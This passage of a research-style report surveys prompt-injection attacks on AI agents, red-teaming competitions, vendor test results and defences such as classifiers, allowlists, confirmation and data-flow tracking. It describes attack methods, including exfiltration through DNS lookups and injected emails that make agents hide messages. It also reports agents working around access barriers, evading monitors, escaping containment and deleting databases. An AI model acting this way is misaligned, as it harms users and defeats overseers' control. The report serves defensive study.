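The first large competition for attacking agents, organised with the UK's AI Security Institute, ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Participants tried to make 22 models carry out 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 succeeded, and awarded $171,800. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) includes an example in which a user persuades a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records, so the results cover direct attacks by users as well as indirect prompt injection.

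In the open competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, about 3.4% of attack attempts succeeded. The researchers then built a benchmark from the competition's data, and the attack success rate was close to 100% for every agent they tested. A benchmark can leave out the poor attempts that make up most of an open competition.

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena followed in late 2025, with the UK institute, its US counterpart and several AI companies as partners. It lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. Dziemian and colleagues describe 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tools such as email, 15 involved coding and 8 involved operating a computer through its screen. In one, the user asks for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and must get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the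 summary.

Participants saw the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide what it had done. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether the agent's final answer revealed the attack.

The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 of them (3.2%). Only attempts submitted for judging could count as successes, and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions succeeded.

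The share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look much worse when counted by scenario, because participants beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes against each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate, so there was little sign that participants were running out of ideas.

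After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with 53% on Qwen3 VL, the most vulnerable model. The 44 attacks in this set that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark made from attacks on weak models would therefore make a strong model look safer than it is.

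Participants knew more about the agent than most real attackers would, which raises these rates, but they had only one turn to attack, which lowers them. Dziemian and colleagues call the results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability. That seems too strong, because OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, later succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in an internal copy of the arena, compared with 13% for the human participants.

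*Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists further rounds of Gray Swan's arena in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty, sponsored by several AI companies, for indirect prompt injection against production agent harnesses. The bounty is a valuable change because participants attack the software that customers use as well as the model.

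### The US government's hijacking evaluations

The US partner in the late 2025 competition was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. After its own first experiments with indirect prompt injection, which it calls "agent hijacking," it concluded that testers should keep improving their shared benchmarks and adapt their attacks to each new system.

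CAISI later evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that they were easier to hijack than leading US models. In some cases, attackers could more easily trick them into sending phishing emails, running malware or giving away a user's login details.

CAISI also helped design the analysis of the late 2025 competition and receives its attack data. It recommends such comparisons to people choosing a model for an agent, because the models differed sharply and the more capable ones were not always more resistant. In the competition, attackers succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro almost twice as often as against Kimi K2, although the two models had similar scores on a difficult science test.

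### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic and OpenAI include prompt-injection results in the system cards they publish with new models. The main figures from 2026 use several different units.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, without safeguards | 78.6% | At least one success by the 200th attempt |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use | 0% | 129 scenarios |
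| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 2.0% | At least one success in 15 attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 3.77% | Each attempt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | 27.0% | At least one success in 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 0.21% | Each attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark | 8.5% | At least one success in 15 attempts |
| GPT-6 Sol | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | 2.87% | Each attempt |

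OpenAI reports its own results as the share of attacks that a model resists. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% in the September card. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives Sol's score from OpenAI's 7 October figures. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra and 2.87% of the time against Sol, which is about 14 times as often. A company that tests its agent on one GPT-6 model cannot assume the same resistance from another.

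Direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded about 0.01% of the time against both models. This is the less relevant figure for someone whose assistant reads strangers' email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are success rates in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

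OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist injections. A model could learn to resist GPT-Red's style of attack without becoming equally resistant to others, so Gray Swan's external test is an important check. GPT-6 Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, so the improvement probably isn't limited to GPT-Red's attacks.

The formula for repeated attempts cannot convert one company test's results into the other's, because the two tests use different attacks and scenarios. At a success rate of 3.77% per attempt, an attacker would have a 44% chance of succeeding against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts, but the Gray Swan figure is 27.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, a rate of 0.21% would give only about a 3% chance, but the Gray Swan figure is 8.5%.

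Anthropic's best result is for browser use, where The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. The observed success rate is therefore zero whether measured per attempt or per scenario. But if the scenarios were a random sample of all those an attacker might use, the result would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3% per scenario.

Even so, the improvement since the previous autumn is large. In an earlier browser test by Anthropic, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards. A month later, in December 2025, OpenAI said that some attacks on AI browsers such as its own ChatGPT Atlas would probably persist, according to Fortune (2025). Opus 5's score shows that attacks that persist need not succeed often, though it does not prove OpenAI wrong.

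Only the Gray Swan results allow even a rough comparison between the two companies. After 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. This is fair evidence that the Claude models resist this kind of attack better, but not that a GPT-6 agent is four times as likely to be hijacked in use. OpenAI tested a version with safeguards enabled, on 1,810 attacks chosen from two of the 2026 rounds. A strict comparison would need the same attacks, safeguards and reasoning settings for every model.

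After the late 2025 competition, Gray Swan gave participating companies the attacks on their own models to help them improve. But if a company trains on attacks from a round that later supplies a benchmark, the benchmark partly measures how well the model has memorized those attacks.

When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks from the late 2025 competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. These rates come from a curated set of attacks, so they can't be compared with the 0.21% or the 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The agent-swarm tests cover newer Gemini models, up to Gemini 4 Argon, but with Google's defences outside the model turned off.

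System cards also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, shows that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, so the GPT-6 figures already describe the previous generation.

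### The product around the model

Testing the model alone can make a product look more dangerous or safer than it is. Products often add filters and other safeguards. These lowered the attack success rate within 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. In the earlier browser test of Opus 4.5, they lowered the success rate per attack from 8.0% to 1.4%.

Testing the model alone would not reveal that its harness trusts a stranger's settings file, as Gemini CLI did, or that the browser it uses has a flaw, as in Meta Muse. Results also depend on the task, so a single score for the model would hide differences between tasks. VentureBeat reports that the attacks that often worked on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment.

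### Attackers with more time

Real attackers have no three-week deadline or limit of 15 attempts. Someone who sends the same kind of email to thousands of companies gets thousands of attempts and needs only one success to make money. Attackers can also try again when a vendor changes the model or adds a tool.

An attacker's skill matters as much as time. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few participants disproportionately influenced the results. One person's family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An average over all participants gives little indication of what that person could do. A success rate per attacker would show this unevenness, but the published results mostly give rates per attempt and per scenario.

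### Mistakes without an attacker

An agent that resists every injection can still delete the wrong database by mistake. OpenAI tests for such mistakes separately by giving models tasks in simulated email, messaging and sales programs. The tasks include ambiguous instructions and items that are easy to confuse, but each can be completed safely.

GPT-6 Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.4% of these tests, compared with 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. By default, users also get a confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when the model should ask for approval. With this policy, the rates were 3.0% for Astra and 8.0% for Sol. Astra exposed private data in 4.3% of the relevant tests without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI designed the tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary work may be lower.

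Another test begins just after the model has met a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. Anthropic calls this behaviour persistence. Even 19% is high for an agent with access to someone's accounts. OpenAI notes that most of the situations were low-stakes and that its other safeguards, which were switched off for the test, would probably have stopped many of these attempts.

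### When a model recognises a test

A model may detect signs of a test, such as an implausible company name or an email that exists only to contain an attack. If it then behaves more carefully than it would in real use, the published attack success rate will be too low. OpenAI lists this problem, called *evaluation awareness*, as a limitation of its alignment tests. OpenAI also looks for references to grading or monitoring in a model's written reasoning, but a model could detect a test without mentioning it there.

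Tests based on real work should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested than invented scenarios do. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff's work with Codex, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the results of the other tests, although OpenAI's staff are not typical customers and the simulation did not measure prompt injection specifically.

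After release, a vendor can also watch what agents do in real use. OpenAI now monitors everything GPT-6 Astra does with tools for customers, which takes considerable computing power. Such monitoring could catch failures that no tester thought of, but it will not catch everything. In OpenAI's tests, Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to try.

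## What repairs do vendors make, and what does each one stop?

A vendor whose agent can be hijacked may retrain the model, add software that checks the model's inputs and outputs, limit what the agent is allowed to do, or ask the user to approve more actions. Most products combine several of these repairs.

Wang and colleagues tested many of these repairs under similar conditions, running 62 of their rebuilt incidents with defences taken from the original report or the vendor's fix. For 25 of these incidents, they also wrote an adaptive variant, which pursues the same harm but is designed to get past the defence. These are the totals for all five models.

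| Kind of defence | Harmful sessions, basic test | Harmful sessions, adaptive variant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tools, such as allowlists, narrow credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by the user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

Each kind of defence faced a different set of incidents, so small differences between the rows mean little.

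### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

A vendor trains a model against prompt injection by hiding an attacker's instructions in practice tasks and rewarding the model for finishing the tasks without following those instructions. OpenAI does this with its automated attacker, GPT-Red. Users don't have to configure anything, and the training can help with any document the model reads, however it reached the context.

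Resistance to attacks has improved a lot. The Decoder reported in late 2025 that attackers given ten attempts against the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 33.6% of the time on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, lists ten-attempt rates of 3.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.7% for Fable 5.1 on a later Gray Swan benchmark. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two benchmarks use different attacks. For example, Opus 5's rate after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% to 4.8% after benchmark changes that included 670 new attacks.

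Training a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text can go too far. An agent that ignored all of them could not follow a software manual or the steps on a help page. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, Gray Swan and several universities, points out that learning from such material is one of the main reasons to use an agent. The model therefore has to choose which instructions to follow, and an attacker can try to trick it into following the wrong ones.

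A simpler alternative is to add a rule to the system prompt or mark retrieved text as untrusted. Google chose this kind of repair for its Gemini CLI Action after the Comment and Control report. How well it works depends heavily on the model. Wang and colleagues tested such instructions or labels in 39 sessions with each model. GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in none of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 11, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 10.

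### Classifiers that screen inputs and actions

Microsoft screened Copilot's input with a classifier, a model trained to sort input into harmless and suspicious. The EchoLeak email got past it because its instructions were addressed to a human reader.

Anthropic uses two kinds of classifier, which Claude Code's auto mode combines. The first, which Anthropic calls a probe, inspects the result of each tool call and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. The second reviews each action before it runs. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it looks for potentially destructive steps such as deleting large numbers of files. It could also catch an agent's own mistakes, because it examines the action and doesn't need to find an attacker's text.

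The system card for Fable 5.1 shows how much they help. The rates are per attempt.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attack success without these safeguards | Attack success with them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 0.07% | 0.07% (probes) |
| Browser use | 2.64% | 0% (auto mode) |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% (probes) |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% (probes) |

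The stronger attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Even with the probes on, it succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40. Anthropic regards this as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, since an outside attacker could not normally practise on the target for so long.

The protection a classifier gives depends heavily on its quality. Anthropic's original safeguards lowered the success rate of browser attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved version cut it to 1.4%.

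For users, the main drawback of classifiers is false alarms, which interrupt legitimate work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's engineering team found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions. This figure does not show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, though Anthropic presents it as a sign that the classifier is effective without being disruptive.

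A classifier meant to stop one kind of misuse can also make a different attack easier. Fable 5.1 has a classifier for requests that might assist a cyberattack, and when it detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened for about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger coding attacker. Every successful attack came through the older model, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This comparison may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance to attack, because the classifier may have diverted the most dangerous requests to the older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

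### Closing the way out

A vendor can also block the route by which data leaves. After a researcher showed that Claude's chat program could leak a user's details by spelling them out through the links it followed, Anthropic stopped it from following links on pages it had fetched. This repair is more dependable than training against one particular attack, because an attacker cannot get around it by rewording the injected instructions.

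Closing the route prevents only theft, and the user loses the features that depended on it, such as images in answers or an agent's ability to browse from one page to the next.

Some of the routes that developers miss do not look like ways to send data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could contact unknown domains but made an exception for a common network-testing command. To contact a site by name, a computer must first look up the site's numerical address. An injected instruction could make Claude Code run the command with a secret in the name, and the lookup would carry the secret to the attacker's server.

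Some agents need an outward connection to do their job. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send email. An injection can make it write a plausible message that contains sensitive data, and a network filter won't block the message because email is permitted traffic.

### Narrower credentials and allowlists

*Least privilege* is the security principle of giving each program only the permissions its task requires. Replit, for example, separated its development and production databases. Such a limit holds whether the danger comes from an attacker, a lost instruction or a bad decision by the model. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping production credentials in an account that the agent cannot use.

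An allowlist names the commands, websites or tools that an agent may use, and a deny-list names those it may not. Both are easy to add, but they often recognise only one form of an action. Three of the adaptive variants by Wang and colleagues exploited this:

- One check blocked the pages that a website's robots.txt file asks automated visitors to avoid. The researchers moved the data to a page the file did not list, and GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions.
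- Another check stopped the agent from entering a saved password on a site the user had not named. The variant offered a button that reused an existing login, and GPT-5.6-luna pressed it in one of three sessions.
- A third scanned outgoing messages for account balances. The variant asked for the balances as an attached file, which the check did not scan.

With tool checks in place, harm occurred in 4% of sessions in the basic tests and 28% in the adaptive variants. These figures combine results for lists, narrow credentials and spending caps. A credential that cannot delete anything should hold up better than a list because it doesn't rely on matching wording, but the combined figures don't show whether it does.

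In the talk that Poireault reports, Ariel Fogel of OWASP also said that allowlists made some attacks easier, because they had already approved the commands the attacker needed, and that in other attacks the agent's own output changed the boundaries of its sandbox. An agent should therefore have no way to edit its own restrictions. OpenAI's duplicate-issue workflow broke this rule because it allowed one Codex run to write the instructions for the next.

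Tight limits also take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. A user who tires of this may turn the sandbox off.

### Approval tied to content

An approved tool can change later, as the WhatsApp demonstration by Invariant Labs showed. A program can detect the change with a hash, a short code calculated from text. Changing even one character produces a different hash.

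Wang and colleagues compared two versions of this approval. In the first, the agent remembered the name of the tool its user had approved. The tool's description then changed to include malicious instructions, and harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions. In the second, the program stored a hash of the approved description, checked it at every call, and refused the tool if the description no longer matched. No harm occurred in 16 sessions, and the check did not rely on the model to notice the change.

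A matching hash shows only that a tool's description hasn't changed. The hash will still match if the description was malicious when the user approved it, or if a tool on someone else's server starts to behave differently but keeps the same description. In another replication, a mail server secretly added a recipient to outgoing messages, and GPT-5.6-luna used it in all three sessions. A hash of the server's description would not reveal that kind of change.

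The cost to the user is a new request for approval whenever a tool's author rewrites the description, even to correct a spelling mistake.

### Asking the user

In the tests by Wang and colleagues, none of the five models caused harm when the user had to confirm actions. However, the user was a program that approved only actions requested in the task, and real users are much less careful.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably for safe commands, so the percentage alone does not prove that people have stopped reading them. Better evidence comes from a test reported by Hyrax, a software blog, in which people blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) and auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only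 about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the classifier, because agents that rarely stop for approval can take on longer jobs, but the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default on most plans for individuals and small teams, in effect replacing user approval, one of the oldest safeguards for agents, with a model. Large companies and developers who use Anthropic's API still have to turn auto mode on.

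Requiring confirmation can also stop useful work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 94 of 234 tasks (40%) without a defence but 7 of 27 (26%) when it had to ask for confirmation. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent stopped at the confirmation request or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it, but the two sets of tasks were different, so this does not mean that confirmation helped.

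Vendors can reduce the number of approval requests by asking only about actions with serious consequences. TechRepublic recommends mandatory approval for payments, the use of credentials, data exports, changes to access and destructive operations. Vendors can also ask users to approve whole plans. Hyrax notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes and evidently read them more closely than single commands.

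Meta's "rule of two" is based on the lethal trifecta. An agent may have two of the three capabilities in a session without supervision, but a session that combines all three requires human approval. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, because researchers have shown attacks that need only two of the capabilities.

### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking records the source of each piece of data and restricts what the agent may do with it. CaMeL, a research design, is the best-known example for agents.

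Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the plumber's latest invoice to an accountant. In CaMeL, a model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python before it sees any retrieved text. The program finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the message. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source. Before sending the message, the software checks a policy, for example that the recipient's address must come from the user or the address book. If hidden text in the emailed invoice supplies a different address, the label shows that the address came from an email, and the software blocks the message.

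This check does not depend on recognising an injection, so rewording one helps an attacker little. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that it also works with models the developer cannot retrain. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, only Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in the adaptive variants. GPT-5.6-luna completed 18 of 27 tasks under data-flow tracking, far more than under confirmation.

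Labels are hard to track when a model combines material from several sources. If it summarises a payroll file and a stranger's email together, nobody can tell which words came from which source. To be safe, the summary has to be labelled both private and untrusted, so it can't be sent out or acted on. After enough steps, nearly everything has every label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this problem, called label explosion, as unsolved for language models.

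Strict policies also block legitimate requests. If a user asks the assistant to pay a plumber's invoice, the account number has to come from the plumber's email, which is the kind of source the policy is meant to treat as untrusted. The designer can allow an exception or have the assistant ask the user, but an attacker could exploit either choice with a forged invoice. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some Python features make a plan hard to analyse in advance, which weakens the security guarantees.

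Anthropic originally limited which addresses Claude's chat program could visit, a simple form of data-flow tracking. The attack that spelled out a user's details got around this limit because the choice of links revealed the details, even though no single address contained them. A tracking system that labels only the data in each request will miss information leaked this way.

### Warnings about ordinary hazards

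Filters for injected instructions can't stop mistakes an agent makes on its own. Limiting the agent's credentials and requiring confirmation still help, but they can also prevent the agent from doing its job. Wang and colleagues tried a less restrictive repair, adding a short warning after each tool output.

They chose situations in which a model had already caused harm at least twice in three sessions, and changed one thing at a time. Most of these situations involved no attacker. In the Replit reconstruction, for instance, the agent received a warning that running the tests would delete the production database.

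| Change | Share of sessions with harm |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| User repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Note that states only the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Warning that names the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |

The ranges cover the five models. The full warning cut harm to 1 of 40 sessions for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but other models still caused harm in up to 62% of sessions. Interrupting the models with a neutral note was not enough. Stating the consequence mattered for Sonnet 4.6, which still caused harm in 58% of sessions when the note gave only the hazard.

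A safe alternative, such as a second test command that used a temporary database, helped little if the agent had to find it. When the user's task named the alternative, harm fell to between 17% and 60%.

Wang and colleagues advise giving the warning at the moment of the action, but their data on single sessions do not clearly support that timing. In 19 harmful sessions, an early warning worked and a late one did not, while the reverse was true in only 6. In most sessions where warnings helped, either timing worked.

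A warning hardly burdens the user, but someone has to know about the hazard to write one. The researchers knew because they had built it into the test. A vendor could write warnings for common dangers, such as a test suite connected to a live database or a placeholder for a file stored online, but not for hazards nobody has anticipated.

### Does the repair belong in the model or around it?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats any program it runs. A separate program, the *reference monitor*, should check every action against an explicit policy. It would then block forbidden actions even if the model were tricked, mistaken or hostile.

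The argument rests partly on history. Researchers spent years trying to make image-recognition models resist manipulated pictures, but attackers repeatedly defeated the defences. The same has happened with language models, and Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and others in which adaptive attacks bypassed 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Similarly, Anthropic's stronger coding attacker succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 without probes.

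The paper also examines eleven real attacks on products including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude Code. In all eleven, information went somewhere a sound policy would have forbidden. Another advantage of explicit policies is that narrowing them never permits something they used to block. Retraining doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic, for example, warns that Opus 5.5 is in some circumstances more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

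The laboratories' best evidence for training is that newer models resist prompt injection better in practice. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that, in its tests of agent safety, Opus 5 had improved most in resisting prompt injection, and OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. In independent tests, Wang and colleagues reran eight published injection attacks with product details restored. The older GPT-4.1-mini followed five, while each of the five newer models followed at most four and some followed none. In a wider set of tests with untrusted instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions. Changes to the surrounding software do not explain these differences between models.

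Neither company claims that training is sufficient. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that even a 1% attack success rate was a "meaningful risk" and that no browser agent was immune. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that Opus 5's attack success rate across 129 browser scenarios was zero only with auto mode on, and 3.7% without it. The systems paper accepts that better models reduce the burden on other defences.

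Sources disagree about what can serve as the independent check. Anthropic reasons that an attack on auto mode has to defeat two separate layers, the probes on incoming text and the classifier on outgoing actions. Both layers are models, however, and the systems paper argues that a model acting as a monitor gives no precise guarantee of what it will refuse. It adds that attackers can prepare a separate attack for each component and combine them. Anthropic's browser results do not settle the disagreement, because its testers developed the attacks against the older Opus 4.7 and reused them without adapting them to auto mode.

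The systems approach relies on a reference monitor, which needs a policy to enforce, but users give agents vague requests. No known method reliably turns "sort out my travel for next week" into exact rules about what the agent may read, buy and send. If a model writes the rules, it may get them wrong, which makes the monitor less dependable than it was meant to be.

Containment can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The systems paper attributes this to poor implementation, because a shared package service could contact the internet for the agents and let them exchange messages. This explanation is convincing, but one could blame incomplete enforcement after almost any escape, so the general claim that containment fails because of poor implementation is hard to test.

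Present evidence supports the systems side's view that the model should not be the only barrier, particularly where a developer can state the rule in advance. Ordinary software can enforce a ban on deleting the production database more reliably than any model can. Such rules cover only part of an agent's work. For now, either a model or a user, who may be tired, still has to judge whether a particular email to a particular person is what the user wanted.

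## How can anyone tell whether a fix worked?

Testers usually check a fix by replaying the original proof-of-concept attack. If it worked on the old version and fails on the new one, they mark the flaw as fixed. But an attacker may still be able to exploit the same weakness another way, and the fix may have broken something useful.

In *PATCHBENCH*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much a check against the original proof of concept misses when AI agents write the repairs. They gave 11 agents 213 flaws from real C and C++ programs. The three best agents stopped more than 97% of the original proofs of concept, but their success rate fell to between 75% and 82% when the researchers tried several related inputs for each flaw. Only about half of the repairs also preserved the program's normal behaviour. Across all 11 agents, checking only the original proof of concept inflated the success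 rate by a factor of 1.83.

In one example, the compiler for mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language, sometimes packed a function's arguments wrongly. The program crashed later, when another component tried to read them. An agent added a check where the program crashed. This stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still packed arguments wrongly, so other functions could crash in the same way and some programs could silently produce wrong results.

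Shen and colleagues chose flaws whose cause lies away from the point of the crash. Shallow repairs are most likely to fail on such flaws, so the inflation would probably be smaller for a random set.

### PraisonAI's second path

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for building teams of agents, can load extra tools (pieces of code) from a file in its working folder. Its first versions did this without asking the operator, so anyone who could place a file there could run code. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-40287, by making PraisonAI load such files only if the operator had turned on a setting.

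They added this check to two files of PraisonAI's code, but a third file that also loaded tools still had no check, according to OSV's advisory *GHSA-xcmw-grxf-wjhj* (2026). That flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2026-44334, and a severity score of 8.4.

*Beyond the Patch* (Garware, 2026) tested both paths in three versions of PraisonAI in November 2026 by trying to load a harmless file with the setting turned off.

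| Version | Path in the original report | Path through the third file |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

Version 4.6.31 blocked the original attack, but the flaw was still open through the third file until version 4.6.32. Anyone who tested 4.6.31 by replaying the original attack would have wrongly concluded that the flaw was gone.

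Version 4.6.32 passed both of Garware's tests, but the same weakness remained elsewhere in PraisonAI. Rapid7 lists a third identifier, CVE-2026-47398, for two places in a fourth file where PraisonAI still ran code without the check, and gives 4.6.40 as the fixed version. Garware describes a path in that file, which he did not test, as unpatched. That conflicts with Rapid7's entry unless they mean different code.

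An advisory can also list the wrong fixed version. The records for the first PraisonAI flaw give 4.5.139 as the fixed release, but Garware found that the check was missing from that package and first appeared in 4.5.140. For a flaw in CrewAI, another agent framework, the CVE record gave no fixed version, and outside databases treated every release after 1.10.2rc1 as safe. In Garware's test, a tool could still write outside its permitted folder in version 1.11.0, but not in 1.11.1.

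### Three verdicts instead of two

A failed attack may mean that the repair works, or it may mean that the test is broken. The test file might be in the wrong place, or the program might have crashed before it reached the code in question. Garware therefore pairs each attack with a *positive control*, a legitimate action that uses the same code and has to succeed. For PraisonAI, the control loads the same harmless file with the operator's setting turned on. There are three possible verdicts:

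- **Violation:** the legitimate action succeeds, and so does the forbidden one.
- **No violation observed:** the legitimate action succeeds and the forbidden one fails.
- **Inconclusive:** the legitimate action fails, so the test says nothing about the repair.

Without a positive control, which checks that the program still accepts permitted files, a program that refused every file would look repaired. The matched controls in the rebuilt incidents instead leave out a suspected cause to see whether the harm disappears.

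Garware also ran the PraisonAI test in 14 staged situations, most of which contained a deliberate fault, and got the expected verdict every time. The method is deliberately cautious, so it counts a real violation as inconclusive if the legitimate action fails for an unrelated reason.

A result of "no violation observed" applies only to the specific test, version and settings used. The path Rapid7 lists in the fourth file shows why Garware avoids the word "secure".

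The study covers only six cases from four frameworks. Garware picked them because each had a recent CVE and versions from before and after the repair that could run offline. Only PraisonAI had a separate second path. The other five cases compare an old version with a new one, and Garware had reported one of those flaws. The PraisonAI test called the loading functions directly instead of carrying out a full attack over a network. Nobody else has reproduced the results. The study is good evidence that a replay can mislead, but it cannot show how often that happens.

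### When the model has to follow the repair

PraisonAI's check is ordinary code that either runs or doesn't, but a repair to a skill is often a sentence that the model has to read and follow.

*SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scans skills for weaknesses and proposes repairs. The system flagged 168 of 954 popular skills. Three reviewers examined 100 of its findings and confirmed 84 by majority vote. The system had produced complete repairs for 75 of the confirmed findings. The reviewers read these repairs and judged 65 effective.

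The researchers then tested five of the flagged skills on six models. They placed attacks in material each skill would normally read, such as a web page or a support ticket, and counted an attack as successful only if it had a visible effect inside the test container.

| Weakness in the skill | Successful attacks before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gives access to a logged-in browser without a password | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
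| Runs web content as a command | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Runs code from a stranger's pull request | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Inserts unchecked text into a command | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Sends a login credential to another company | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Total | 13 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

The three remaining failures had two causes. The repaired browser skill correctly told the model to show the user a warning and wait for agreement, but DeepSeek V4 Flash ran the next step immediately without doing either. In the credential skill, the new prohibition was in the troubleshooting section. DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro went straight from loading the skill to running its script, and neither mentioned the prohibition. Moving it to the main instructions might help with the credential skill, but the browser skill failure calls for a check outside the model.

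Before the repairs, all six models described the attacks on the second and third skills as suspicious or unsafe, but some of them carried out the attacks anyway.

The fall from 13 to 3 is encouraging, but the results for individual skills are much weaker evidence. The attack on the fourth skill failed on every model even before the repair, so its failure afterwards can't show whether the repair worked. The researchers also ran each model only once with each version of a skill, so some of the changes may be luck. They did not establish whether the repaired skills still did everything they were meant to do.

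### What zero failures prove

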